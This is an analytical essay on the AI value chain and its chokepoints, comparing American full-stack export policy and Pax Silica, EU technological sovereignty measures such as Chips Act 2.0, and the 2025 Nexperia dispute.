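# American, European and Chinese strategies for the AI value chain

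## The AI value chain and its chokepoints

The AI value chain is the sequence of activities that turns raw materials, machines, labour and data into AI systems in use, together with the rules that govern those activities. No country controls the whole chain. At some steps, only a few firms, occasionally just one, can do the work, and a newcomer would need years to learn it. Such a step is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can refuse to supply others. Much of American, European and Chinese AI policy aims to control chokepoints or to avoid depending on those that others control.

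Writers also use "AI supply chain" and "AI stack" for much the same thing. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, distinguishes supply-chain studies, which follow the technical parts from one firm to the next, from value-chain studies, which also examine how the parties divide the work and the profit.

### The layers

*Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), by two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, divides the chain into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. Those layers are enough for the paper's subject, competition between firms. Analysing what governments can do to one another requires at least three more, because states also fight over minerals, the treatment of the people who label data, and standards. *From Minerals to Memes* (2025),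 from the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, likewise begins with energy, water and minerals, but has no separate category for data labellers.

| Layer | What it adds | Counterpart in the five-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Purified silicon, metals and gases for chip factories | None |
| Chips | Fast arithmetic | Hardware |
| Data centres | Power, cooling and networks for thousands of chips at once | Cloud infrastructure |
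| Data labour | Human judgements, such as which of two answers is better | None |
| Datasets | The text, images and recordings from which a model learns | Training data |
| Models | The general ability to write, answer or act | Foundation models |
| Applications | A product that a person or firm can use | AI applications |
| Standards | Technical and legal requirements for everything above | None |

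The chip layer includes accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend. Unlike an ordinary processor, which handles a few streams of instructions quickly, an accelerator performs thousands of multiplications in parallel. This suits AI models because they consist largely of enormous tables of numbers to multiply. Nvidia designs its chips but leaves the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan.

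The foundry prints the design onto a disc of silicon by lithography. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, chemicals etch the pattern into the material beneath, and the factory repeats the process for dozens of layers. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths, and the finest need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). To keep the processor from spending much of its time waiting for data, the manufacturer places high-bandwidth memory beside it. This memory consists of chips stacked on top of one another, with a very large number of short connections. Advanced packaging joins the processor and these stacks on a common base, so that they work as one device.

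The finished hardware is used for training and inference. In training, a program runs a model over a dataset and adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, to reduce its errors. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can use the model. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer a request.

### One accelerator and the people who could stop it

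The silicon in an Nvidia accelerator bound for a data centre in the United States comes from quartz. Quartz is common, but purifying the silicon is hard because chipmakers tolerate no more than about one foreign atom in a billion. According to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), Germany and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of the silicon for China, even though China leads the world in raw silicon. The governments of refining countries could therefore prevent the chip from being made, and China's government has this power over several of the metals that a chip factory uses.

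The next step depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only one that can build EUV lithography machines. *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026) relays a description of how these machines produce their light. Lasers hit droplets of molten tin in a vacuum chamber sixty thousand times a second, turning the tin into a plasma far hotter than the surface of the sun. Mirrors from the German firm Zeiss collect the ultraviolet light that the plasma gives off. The Dutch government can refuse an export licence for such a machine, and American pressure has already kept the machines out of China. The German government also has a potential veto through Zeiss.

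Our machine stands in a TSMC factory in Taiwan, where it prints a design that Nvidia's engineers made with electronic design automation software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market for this software, according to *Третину глобального ланцюга постачань AI уряди не помічають у політиці та регулюванні* in the Ukrainian trade magazine Kompyuternoe Obozrenie. The US government can withhold the software, and Liu notes that it has done so to weaken Chinese chip design. It can also forbid TSMC to make particular chips for particular customers, under an extraterritorial control on foreign goods made with American technology. Taiwan's government or a Chinese blockade of the island could also stop production.

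The memory comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and either company or the South Korean government could withhold it. Packaging also requires an insulating film for the base under the chip. The Japanese seasoning maker Ajinomoto controls more than 95 per cent of the world's supply of this film, according to Kompyuternoe Obozrenie. By withholding it, Ajinomoto or the Japanese government could halt production of a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

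An American cloud company then installs the accelerator among many thousands of others. The local electricity utility could delay the installation by refusing a connection. If the buyer had been abroad, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which grants or refuses export licences, might have decided whether the sale could go ahead. Once the machines are running, a developer trains a model on them, using data that annotators have labelled. A court could interrupt the training if it found that the developer had no right to use part of the dataset.

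Suppose a hospital administrator in Lyon opens an application built on the model. Inference runs in a data centre, quite possibly one inside the EU. The developer or the cloud company can cut her off. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that a provider's terms of service can determine who gets access to a model and when an account is suspended. European regulators can order a model off the EU market. The US government can act on the American companies behind the service, and Liu notes that the CLOUD Act gives it a way to obtain data on American-owned servers abroad. A data centre on French soil would not remove this dependence. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports a Stanford study of "sovereign AI" packages from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, which found that the packages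 often gave governments more control over location and jurisdiction but left control of the underlying technology unchanged.

The hospital could instead use an open-weight model, such as Meta's LLaMA or DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download. It could run the model on its own machines, and nobody could take the file back, but it would still have to buy the machines from a supplier.

Refusals along this route also take effect at very different speeds. Suspending an account stops work immediately. Refusing to sell a lithography machine leaves the customer's existing machines running, so the customer feels the loss only some years later, when competitors have moved on to chips with finer features.

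### How much of the chain governments name

A single chip passes through more stages than most AI strategies mention. To measure this gap, Liu and Turobov (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge, divide the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements in *AI supply chain country report*. Each element is a distinct input, service or enabling condition, such as helium, chip design or data-centre capacity. With colleagues, they then read 117 policy and regulatory documents from most of 47 countries and territories, the EU and the OECD, and recorded which elements each one named.

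About a third of all references were to four of the 137 elements: public subsidy and state investment; standards and governance venues; rules on where data are stored and who governs them; and national or specialised datasets. About a third of the elements, a little over 45, did not appear in any document. Europa Press' *Un estudio revela que un tercio de la cadena de suministro global* (2026) places most of these in what the researchers call the physical middle of the chain, which includes chip design, packaging, testing and the manufacture of AI servers. The researchers say that full AI sovereignty, in which one nation runs its own complete chain, is impossible.

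The report also distinguishes two kinds of national position, which rankings usually merge. A country has a headquarters-linked position in an element if a firm based there supplies it, wherever the factory is, and a territorial position if the work happens on its soil, whoever owns the plant. Companies based in Switzerland account for nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam's firms have one position and its territory has four, including the assembly and testing of chips for foreign customers. The two kinds of position give a government different options, since it can regulate a factory it hosts without having any say over the parent company's plans. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind by itself establishes government control.

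On this measure, the United States and China hold several positions in most or all of the layers. Most European countries hold several positions in fewer layers, which is consistent with Europe having ASML and Zeiss but no equivalent of Nvidia. The policies of the United States, China and the EU name elements across more layers than those of other jurisdictions. Japanese firms supply 69 elements, second to the United States and ahead of China, yet Japan's AI policy documents name only three of them. Britain takes part in 41 elements and also names three.

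The paper concludes that many governments do not know their own strengths. The count does not fully support this, because a government may leave chemicals out of its AI strategy when another ministry deals with them. Japan is an example. It restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, so its officials clearly knew about the country's strength in them. The number of positions also does not measure power. Several firms that supply the same element count as one position, and a country with a minor supplier gets the same mark as a country with the world's only supplier.

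### When a step becomes a chokepoint

On paper, many parties could stop the accelerator. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the source of much of the current talk of chokepoints, examines when a government can really do it. In their account, large economic networks tend to grow unevenly, so that a few nodes, the hubs, have far more connections than the rest. To turn a hub against others, a state needs legal authority over it and domestic institutions and norms that let the state use that authority for coercion. It can then collect information from what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

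Their two case studies show why the second condition matters. Banks arrange international transfers through a messaging network called SWIFT. In 2012 the United States and Europe together forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, which Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, treats as an example of a chokepoint in use. On the internet, the United States also had authority over the central companies and could oblige them to hand over information. But it had no domestic institutions through which it could demand that they shut other countries out, so it had no chokepoint there, despite having the same economic weight.

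Market share is therefore a poor guide to chokepoints, because it can understate or overstate a supplier's importance. Specialty gases and chemicals for chipmaking are an industry of roughly $5 billion, but the $1 trillion chip industry depends on them, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026). A ranking by revenue would miss them. Gambacorta and Shreeti put ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market in 2024 at 60 per cent, but a user who lost access could open a rival's chatbot within minutes. They give Nvidia more than 90 per cent of the market for AI chips and three American companies nearly three quarters of cloud computing. Those shares matter more because switching is slow and expensive. Programmers have built their work on CUDA, the software platform that comes with Nvidia's chips, and cloud companies charge customers for moving their data out. Even so,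 Nvidia's share is primarily a commercial advantage for a firm that wants to sell, and the American state can use it as an instrument only through export-control law and an agency that can enforce it.

The other part of the definition is time. Liu recounts that Japan's 2019 restrictions hurt South Korea, which responded by building up its own producers. The framework in *経済安全保障における「重要度」をどう見定めるか* (Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki, 2026) makes this kind of adaptation one of four tests of how critical a dependence is. The first test is where production takes place. The second is whether a supplier country has both the ability and the motive to cut supply, the third is whether a friendly supplier is itself open to coercion or sabotage, and the fourth is how far buyers and producers, at home and worldwide, can adjust. A list of bottlenecks covers only the first test. The second test matters because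 the Netherlands and China may both hold a near-monopoly over something an American factory needs, but they plainly don't pose an equal danger to it.

An older school of thought expects such power to be modest and short-lived. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman take as their main opponents, argued that global networks have several hubs, that dependence usually runs both ways, and that imbalances shrink as others fill the gaps. ASML's position partly supports this view because the company relies on critical parts from German and American firms. If the Dutch government acted alone to withhold machines from either country, ASML would risk losing the parts it needs to build them. The case of South Korea's chemicals also supports Keohane and Nye. EUV lithography fits Farrell and Newman's argument better, since no other company has managed to build the machines.

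Farrell now worries about what happens when every government reads the theory as advice. China may answer further limits on lithography by withholding rare-earth metals. The EU has hubs but has more trouble using them this way, because it splits the relevant powers between Brussels and the member states and so fails the second condition. Farrell sees a security dilemma, in which each power's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to the others, who respond in kind, leaving all of them less safe. A threatened country can also free itself by building a substitute, but the time this takes differs greatly between a chemical, a lithography machine and a file of model weights.

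## The American case for leading and exporting the whole system

American officials hope to leave other countries with little reason to build substitutes for American AI. They want allies to buy from the United States at every layer of the value chain, and they want to keep the most important parts from rivals, above all China. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out this strategy most fully. The State Department has since added Pax Silica, a group of countries that have agreed to cooperate on the supply chain.

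### How a lead becomes the default

Three of President Trump's advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the plan's introduction. Their central claim is that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, described the same goal in January 2026 at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He said the United States has to make the best technology, spread it until American-led systems are "the global default", and secure the supplies that everything else depends on.

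In 2025, the White House considered the United States the world leader in data-centre construction, computing hardware performance and AI models, and wanted to turn this lead into a lasting alliance. The strategy depends on the lead lasting long enough for other countries to act on it. A foreign government may need years to approve and build a data centre, and by then a Chinese supplier may offer something good enough.

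Officials expect adoption to bring lasting influence. A health ministry that buys Nvidia accelerators will find it expensive to leave CUDA, so the first supplier has an advantage in every later sale. But that expectation depends on customers taking the whole American system, and the ministry could run a Chinese open-weight model on its Nvidia machines. The White House called for leading American open models because such models could become global standards in some areas of business and research. Wide use also doesn't guarantee control of the rules, since European regulators apply EU law to American models however many Europeans use them.

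The case for exporting quickly is that unmet foreign demand would send buyers to America's rivals. The White House called failing to meet that demand "an unforced error". It proposed selling chips, data centres, models and applications abroad as one package, known as full-stack export, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The Commerce Department now runs an American AI Exports Program to do this. President Biden's officials had relied much more on restriction, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). Their AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 proposed rules on access to compute around the world and angered allies, and Trump rescinded it. Trump's approach assumes that rivals have enough to sell. If Chinese firms cannot make enough accelerators even for China, a buyer whom American officials turn away has no other supplier, and the United States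 loses little by waiting.

Selling to allies achieves less if rivals obtain the same chips, so the White House also wanted stricter export controls. It recommended checking the location of chips after their sale and controlling the component systems of chipmaking machines as well as complete machines. It asked allies not to "backfill", or sell rivals what American companies may not. If allies did so anyway, it proposed using secondary tariffs, which punish a country for its trade with another, and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the extraterritorial control that already binds TSMC. This part of the plan relies on allies continuing to cooperate under threat, including the Dutch and the Japanese, whose firms are indispensable suppliers to American chipmakers.

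Helberg told a congressional committee that the defining question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and "who will be forced to depend on those who do", New India Abroad reported. The United States itself imports Chinese minerals and components, so the strategy works only if it and its allies can replace them before China can replace American chips.

### Public shares and tariffs

The White House promised to let private companies lead and to remove rules that hinder them, but in chipmaking it has gone well beyond deregulation. Defenders of this approach argue that market prices don't reflect the danger of relying on factories in Taiwan. In their view, a company that buys the cheapest chip saves money every year, but the whole country bears the loss if a blockade stops the supply.

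In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, the only American company that both develops and manufactures the most advanced processors in the United States. About $5.7 billion of this was grant money that the Biden administration had awarded to Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, but had not yet paid. The rest came from a programme for secure military chips. Intel had expected to receive this money without giving up shares. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the deal by arguing that taxpayers should get something back for a subsidy. A month earlier, the White House had promised in the Action Plan to revive chipmaking without "bad deals for the American taxpayer".

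The government took no seat on Intel's board, but it obtained the right to buy another 5 per cent of the company at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its foundry business fell below 51 per cent. This makes it more expensive for Intel to sell the factories, the part of the company most important to national security. The deal divided politicians in unusual ways. Rand Paul, a Republican senator who favours small government, asked whether it was a step towards socialism, while the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders supported it.

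Trump based his chip tariffs on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. In August 2025 he announced a tariff of about 100 per cent on chips, exempting companies that were building factories in the United States. In January 2026 he imposed a much narrower tariff of 25 per cent on certain advanced AI chips, exempting those for American data centres and several other domestic uses. In his proclamation, he argued that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about a tenth of those it needs.

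A tariff makes foreign chips more expensive, which improves the prospects of a factory in Arizona, and an exemption rewards a company that commits to building one. But chip buyers bear the tariff's cost first, so without the exemptions it would have raised the cost of the data centres that the White House wants companies to build quickly.

### Pax Silica

On 12 December 2025, representatives of Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the text as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The declaration covers almost the whole value chain, from energy and mineral refining through chips to frontier models and applications, although its list of layers leaves out datasets and the people who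 label data. The signatories express concern about "non-market practices", overcapacity and dumping, which are common American and European complaints about Chinese industry, but the declaration does not name China.

The signatories' commitments are loose. They "encourage" partnerships, "seek" trusted networks and "intend" to cooperate more closely on investment security. On technology supply, they promise only that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". No government commits to delivering a given number of chips or to giving notice before it restricts them. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information described the declaration as non-binding in its *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

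The declaration is loosely worded and so easy to sign, and the group grew quickly. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined in January 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), and the Philippines followed in April. At a second summit in Washington on 25 June, Helberg announced that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined. The Dutch and German signatures matter most for chips because ASML is Dutch and Zeiss is German. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August. By then, 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. In the text released by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they favour "pro-growth" regulation and agree to explore exporting their AI stack jointly.

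Pax Silica has much more diplomacy than public money behind it. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" $250 million in foreign aid to a Pax Silica Fund, as quoted in the Lokmat Times article *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. That is less than 3 per cent of what the government put into Intel. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) found no record of how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

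The much larger figures in news reports refer to private investors. Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) gave a figure of up to $1 trillion for a consortium that includes SoftBank and the state investors of Singapore and Abu Dhabi, while Techstrong.it gave $4 trillion. Bloomberg's figure, at least, is the total the members manage, not a sum they have pledged to Pax Silica.

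One project is already out for bids. The State Department wants a contractor to build a "Silicon Highway", starting in Panama, on which shipments of AI goods would carry cryptographic proof of their origin. Software would assess the risk of each shipment, and customs officers could clear trusted cargo faster. *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), the notice from the department's Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs, lists the Pax Fund as the source of funding, so the project's budget of up to $50 million probably comes out of the $250 million. Applications closed in August. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm a winner.

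On 15 November 2026, ten members, the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and proposed five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and the protection of technology. The text creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The EU and the Dutch and German governments did not sign, so the agreement to protect sensitive technology does not include the governments with authority over the world's only EUV machines.

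Pax Silica has also met resistance where it plans to build. Its first infrastructure project is a 16.2-square-kilometre economic security zone in New Clark City in the Philippines, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of Filipinos were demonstrating against the zone around the time of the San Francisco signing.

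### Selling to China or denying it

Supporters of this strategy disagree about whether American companies should sell chips to China. Lutnick argued in July 2025 for selling Chinese developers enough of the less advanced chips that they "get addicted to the American technology stack". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, similarly wants Chinese AI researchers, who he estimates make up about half of the world's total, to write their software for American hardware. Sacks has warned that a complete ban would give Huawei a protected home market and the revenue to improve its chips and compete abroad. His position is hard to reconcile with the Action Plan he signed, which treats denying adversaries advanced compute as a matter of national security, unless one reads the plan as covering only the best chips.

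John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' committee on China, holds the opposite view. In 2025 he objected to sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier export rules, because he thought it would still advance Chinese AI considerably. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also opposes selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued in 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. Opponents of these sales argue that Chinese developers are short of compute above all else, so every accelerator sold lets them train or run more models, some of them for the army. They also doubt that the addiction would last, since the Chinese government wants its companies to switch to domestic chips as soon as those are good enough.

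Much of this disagreement is about what China would do without American chips. If its government will support Huawei just as strongly either way, sales create little dependence and mainly add to China's capabilities. But if Huawei needs the customers that Nvidia would otherwise take, a ban helps the competitor it is meant to hold back. Views also depend on timescale, since people who expect AI to transform military power within a few years will value even a short lead, while those who expect decades of commercial competition will worry more about market share. Trump sided with those who favor sales in December 2025, when he allowed Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

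Despite the dispute, the two sides still work together on other issues. Moolenaar and Helberg appeared together at a conference on mineral supply in February 2026, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies transcript *Fireside Discussion with Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (2026).

### The allies' objection

An ally that buys the whole American system has to trust future American governments as well as the present one, and recent policy gives allies reasons to hesitate. The rules on access to American chips changed direction between January and May 2025, and the Action Plan threatens tariffs against partners who do not follow American controls. A commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls the plan's approach to partners "all sticks, few carrots". In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes that critics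 find the group unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, though he still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. In October 2026 Canada and the EU formed an economic security alliance. Their leaders promised in a *Joint Statement* (2026) to work for "a predictable trade environment", though that passage does not mention American tariffs.

The sharpest example came in June 2026, the month the European Commission signed. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported. The department feared that the models could fall into the wrong hands. A single department could thus cut off a foreign customer who had done nothing wrong from the top layer of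 the American system.

A State Department representative replied that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive". Helberg described the cautious release of advanced models as a way to protect friends and partners from attack. Both defended the reason for a restriction, but allies object mainly to its suddenness. Helberg answered the charge that Pax Silica serves only American interests by saying that Israel and the United Arab Emirates had used American technology to build strong industries of their own. These examples show what a favoured partner can gain, but they are weak evidence of how a country in a trade dispute with Washington would fare.

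Helberg's better argument is that the alternative is worse. He told Seth (2026), in *Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths*, that China's export controls on minerals had put American allies "on alert". The controls led to factory closures across the developed world, and Japan still faced shortages after China and the United States reached a truce. Yet China imposed the controls in response to American tariffs, as Seth also notes, so Japanese manufacturers suffered from a dispute that their own ally had escalated.

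Allies can also join Pax Silica while building their own capacity. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty". The signature came shortly after the adoption of a legislative package with the same aim. Helberg prefers "innovation sovereignty" and argued that digital sovereignty would lead countries to invest in duplicating one another's work (Brussels Report, 2026). The duplication is real, but a government that fears losing its supplier may consider it reasonable insurance.

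## The European case for sovereignty and binding rules

European officials call this kind of insurance technological sovereignty, by which they mean being able to choose and run key technologies without depending on a supplier who could cut them off. They do not propose to make everything at home. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposed semiconductor law, aims to reduce "excessive dependencies" while keeping Europe open to trade and partnership.

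### Security, customers and trust

The Commission, which drafts EU laws, bases its case first on security. Car plants stop without chips, so a foreign government that controls the supply can demand concessions in return for restoring it. The EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including those for AI. Allies can also cut off access to technology. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic disable its newest models for all foreign nationals, including Europeans.

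The EU can influence companies through the size of its market. About 450 million people live in the single market, and any company that wants to sell to them has to follow EU law. Public bodies spend around 14 per cent of the EU's economic output on goods and services, so they can also steer demand towards suppliers they trust. This influence is strong over sellers who have a lot to lose, but weak when Europeans can't do without the product. If the EU shut out Nvidia, European AI developers would suffer long before Nvidia did.

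The Commission also treats trust created by law as an economic asset. A hospital cannot inspect a model to find out whether it misreads older patients' scans. If the law requires the developer to test and document the product, the hospital can buy it with less investigation, and careful developers lose fewer sales to careless ones who charge less. A single European rulebook, of which the AI Act is the best-known part, also saves developers from learning 27 national ones. The logic is sound, but it implies that clear rules should help European AI companies grow, and most of them remain small compared with their American competitors. That may be due to a shortage of capital and compute more than to the rules themselves.

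### From the Draghi report to the sovereignty package

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered *The future of European competitiveness*, a report the European Commission had requested. He blamed much of Europe's slow productivity growth on its weakness in digital technology. He found that the EU relied on other countries for more than 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. He estimated that it needed an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year, and he wanted member states to run one joint industrial policy instead of 27 small ones.

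The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan followed in April 2025. It proposed building more public compute, including very large data centres called gigafactories. It also proposed opening up more data, training specialists, encouraging companies to use AI and helping them comply with the AI Act. For AI chips, the plan aimed for "strategic autonomy" in design and production. It consisted mainly of investment and services, and left open how far Europeans should favour European products.

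On 3 June 2026, after several postponements, the Commission presented the Technological Sovereignty Package, which has four parts.

| Part | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Act 2.0 | Proposed law | Chip design, production, demand and shortages |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Proposed law | Data centres and cloud services |
| Open Source Strategy | Policy document | Software that anyone may use and change |
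| Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in Energy | Policy document | Digital technology in the energy system |

The two proposed laws will bind companies only if the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, adopt them. The money is also uncertain. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) describes most of the sums as mobilisation targets, meaning amounts that officials hope public and private investors will spend between them. The largest sum, €200 billion, is for data centres to be built by 2036. Chips would get €120 billion, cloud services, AI and gigafactories would share €100 billion, and open-source software would get €2 billion over seven years.

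### A fifth of the world's chips

The first Chips Act, in force since September 2023, was meant to help double the EU's share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030. EU law normally restricts government subsidies to companies, but under the Act the Commission helped to allow national subsidies for factories that were the first of their kind in Europe. According to the European Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*, it has approved more than 20 such subsidies, for projects worth over €33 billion in public and private money.

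In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, judged the EU very unlikely to reach the target. It cited the Commission's own forecast that the share would rise from 9.8 per cent in 2022 to only 11.7 per cent in 2030. Three months later Intel cancelled its planned factories in Magdeburg, for which the German government had offered about €10 billion. In its evaluation of the Act, the Commission now concedes that such losses and delays show "sovereignty has not yet materially improved".

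The target also gets harder to reach every year because it is a share of a fast-growing market. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) puts world chip sales at $796 billion in 2025 and forecasts $1.91 trillion for 2027. A fifth of the market was worth about $160 billion in 2025 and would be worth about $380 billion in 2027. Most of the growth comes from AI chips and the memory used with them, while European companies specialise in power electronics, sensors and microcontrollers, the small processors that run a washing machine or a car's brakes. Europe's share could therefore fall even if every European factory ran at full capacity.

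The Commission's current figure of less than 10 per cent is also an odd measure of security. It is a share of revenue across the whole chip industry, including design software, materials and manufacturing equipment, and it counts only companies with headquarters in the EU. It therefore includes ASML's sales to Taiwan but not the chips Intel makes in Ireland. A government could make supply more secure by subsidising an American company's factory in Europe without changing the figure.

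With Chips Act 2.0, the Commission wants to create demand as well as supply. It found that European buyers place small, scattered orders, which could leave a new factory with unused capacity. Pooling orders would give the factory enough volume to pay for itself. Public bodies that buy equipment for essential services could weigh security of supply alongside price. The Commission would also extend the rules for first-of-a-kind projects to cover chip design, materials, equipment and packaging. Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026) adds that authorities would have at most 12 months to grant a permit.

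The Commission would also choose "strategic projects" for coordinated public and private funding. Mondaq's *Chips are down* lists AI chips, memory and processors for self-driving cars among the priorities. The most ambitious project is a factory that would combine the most advanced manufacturing with advanced packaging, which no plant in the EU does today. Officials think pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033. Even on that schedule, European AI developers will depend on foreign accelerators for the rest of this decade, and a pilot line makes far fewer chips than a commercial factory.

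The Commission would keep two powers from the first Act for dealing with shortages. One is the priority-rated order, which obliges a factory to serve certain customers before others it has contracts with. According to a leaked draft reported by Euronews (2026), these orders would go to factories that had received public subsidies. The other is joint purchasing, in which the Commission buys on behalf of several countries so that they don't bid against one another.

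Most of the changes apply before a shortage. Companies could share data on their supply chains through a common platform, which would combine the data to protect commercial secrets. After an alert, the Commission could demand information from individual companies, but it would exempt those on the platform, which gives companies a reason to join. The Commission also plans to write a crisis manual by the second quarter of 2027.

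The proposal is not yet law. Industry ministers debated it on 24 September 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026). In November, *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), from the automated legislation tracker BILL, still listed it at first reading, the stage at which Parliament and the Council work out their opening positions. On 2 December, the European Committee of the Regions, the EU's advisory assembly of local and regional politicians, used its *Chips Act 2.0* to ask for simpler procedures. The EU institutions aim to adopt the law in the second quarter of 2027, and until then the first Act applies.

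### Nexperia

In the autumn of 2025, Europe learned how dependent it was on some of the simplest chips on the market. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes basic transistors and diodes, which carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September, the Dutch government issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had invoked since 1952, according to Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025). The order let the economy minister block or reverse the company's decisions while production continued.

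The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) justified the order by citing "serious governance shortcomings" at Nexperia that could deprive Europe of important knowledge and production capacity. The chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had allegedly tried to transfer assets and technology to a foreign entity. FleetPoint's *Nexperia crisis puts carmakers at risk* (2025) reported that a Dutch business court found reasons to doubt that Nexperia was soundly managed and suspended him. Washington had also played a part by placing Wingtech on its entity list, a blacklist for American exports. The day before the Dutch order, it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

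China halted exports of Nexperia's finished products on 4 October, according to Daily Sabah's *Netherlands suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. Nexperia makes many of its wafers, the silicon discs that hold the chips, in Europe. But about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, where workers cut up the wafers and package and test the chips. The Dutch minister's authority over Nexperia's headquarters did not extend to this plant.

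Carmakers and their suppliers had no say in the Dutch decision, but they felt the shortage within weeks. Honda halved output at its plant in Alliston, Ontario, on 27 October and scheduled a complete shutdown from 30 October, according to Caixin Global's *China Netherlands tussle over Nexperia threatens global auto supply chain* (2025). It also stopped a factory in Mexico. On 29 October the European carmakers' association warned that its members might have to halt production within days (TTNews, 2025), although Mercedes-Benz said it had enough chips for the short term. The German parts maker Bosch was also short of chips. DIGITIMES reported that about 2,500 of the 3,300 employees at Bosch's plant in Braga, Portugal, had their hours changed or went on unpaid leave, and that Nissan was cutting production in Japan.

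China eased the export ban as a result of a trade truce that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on at a meeting no European government attended. On 19 November, Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economy minister, suspended his order. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he called the Chinese measures "a show of goodwill".

That ended the emergency, but the dispute continued. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its managers in China for 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion. China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports Wingtech's claim that the defendants had helped to enforce "discriminatory restrictive measures". In July the two governments agreed to encourage the companies to settle. But in August a Chinese court froze Nexperia's holdings in five Chinese subsidiaries. The holdings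 were worth more than €270 million, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026).

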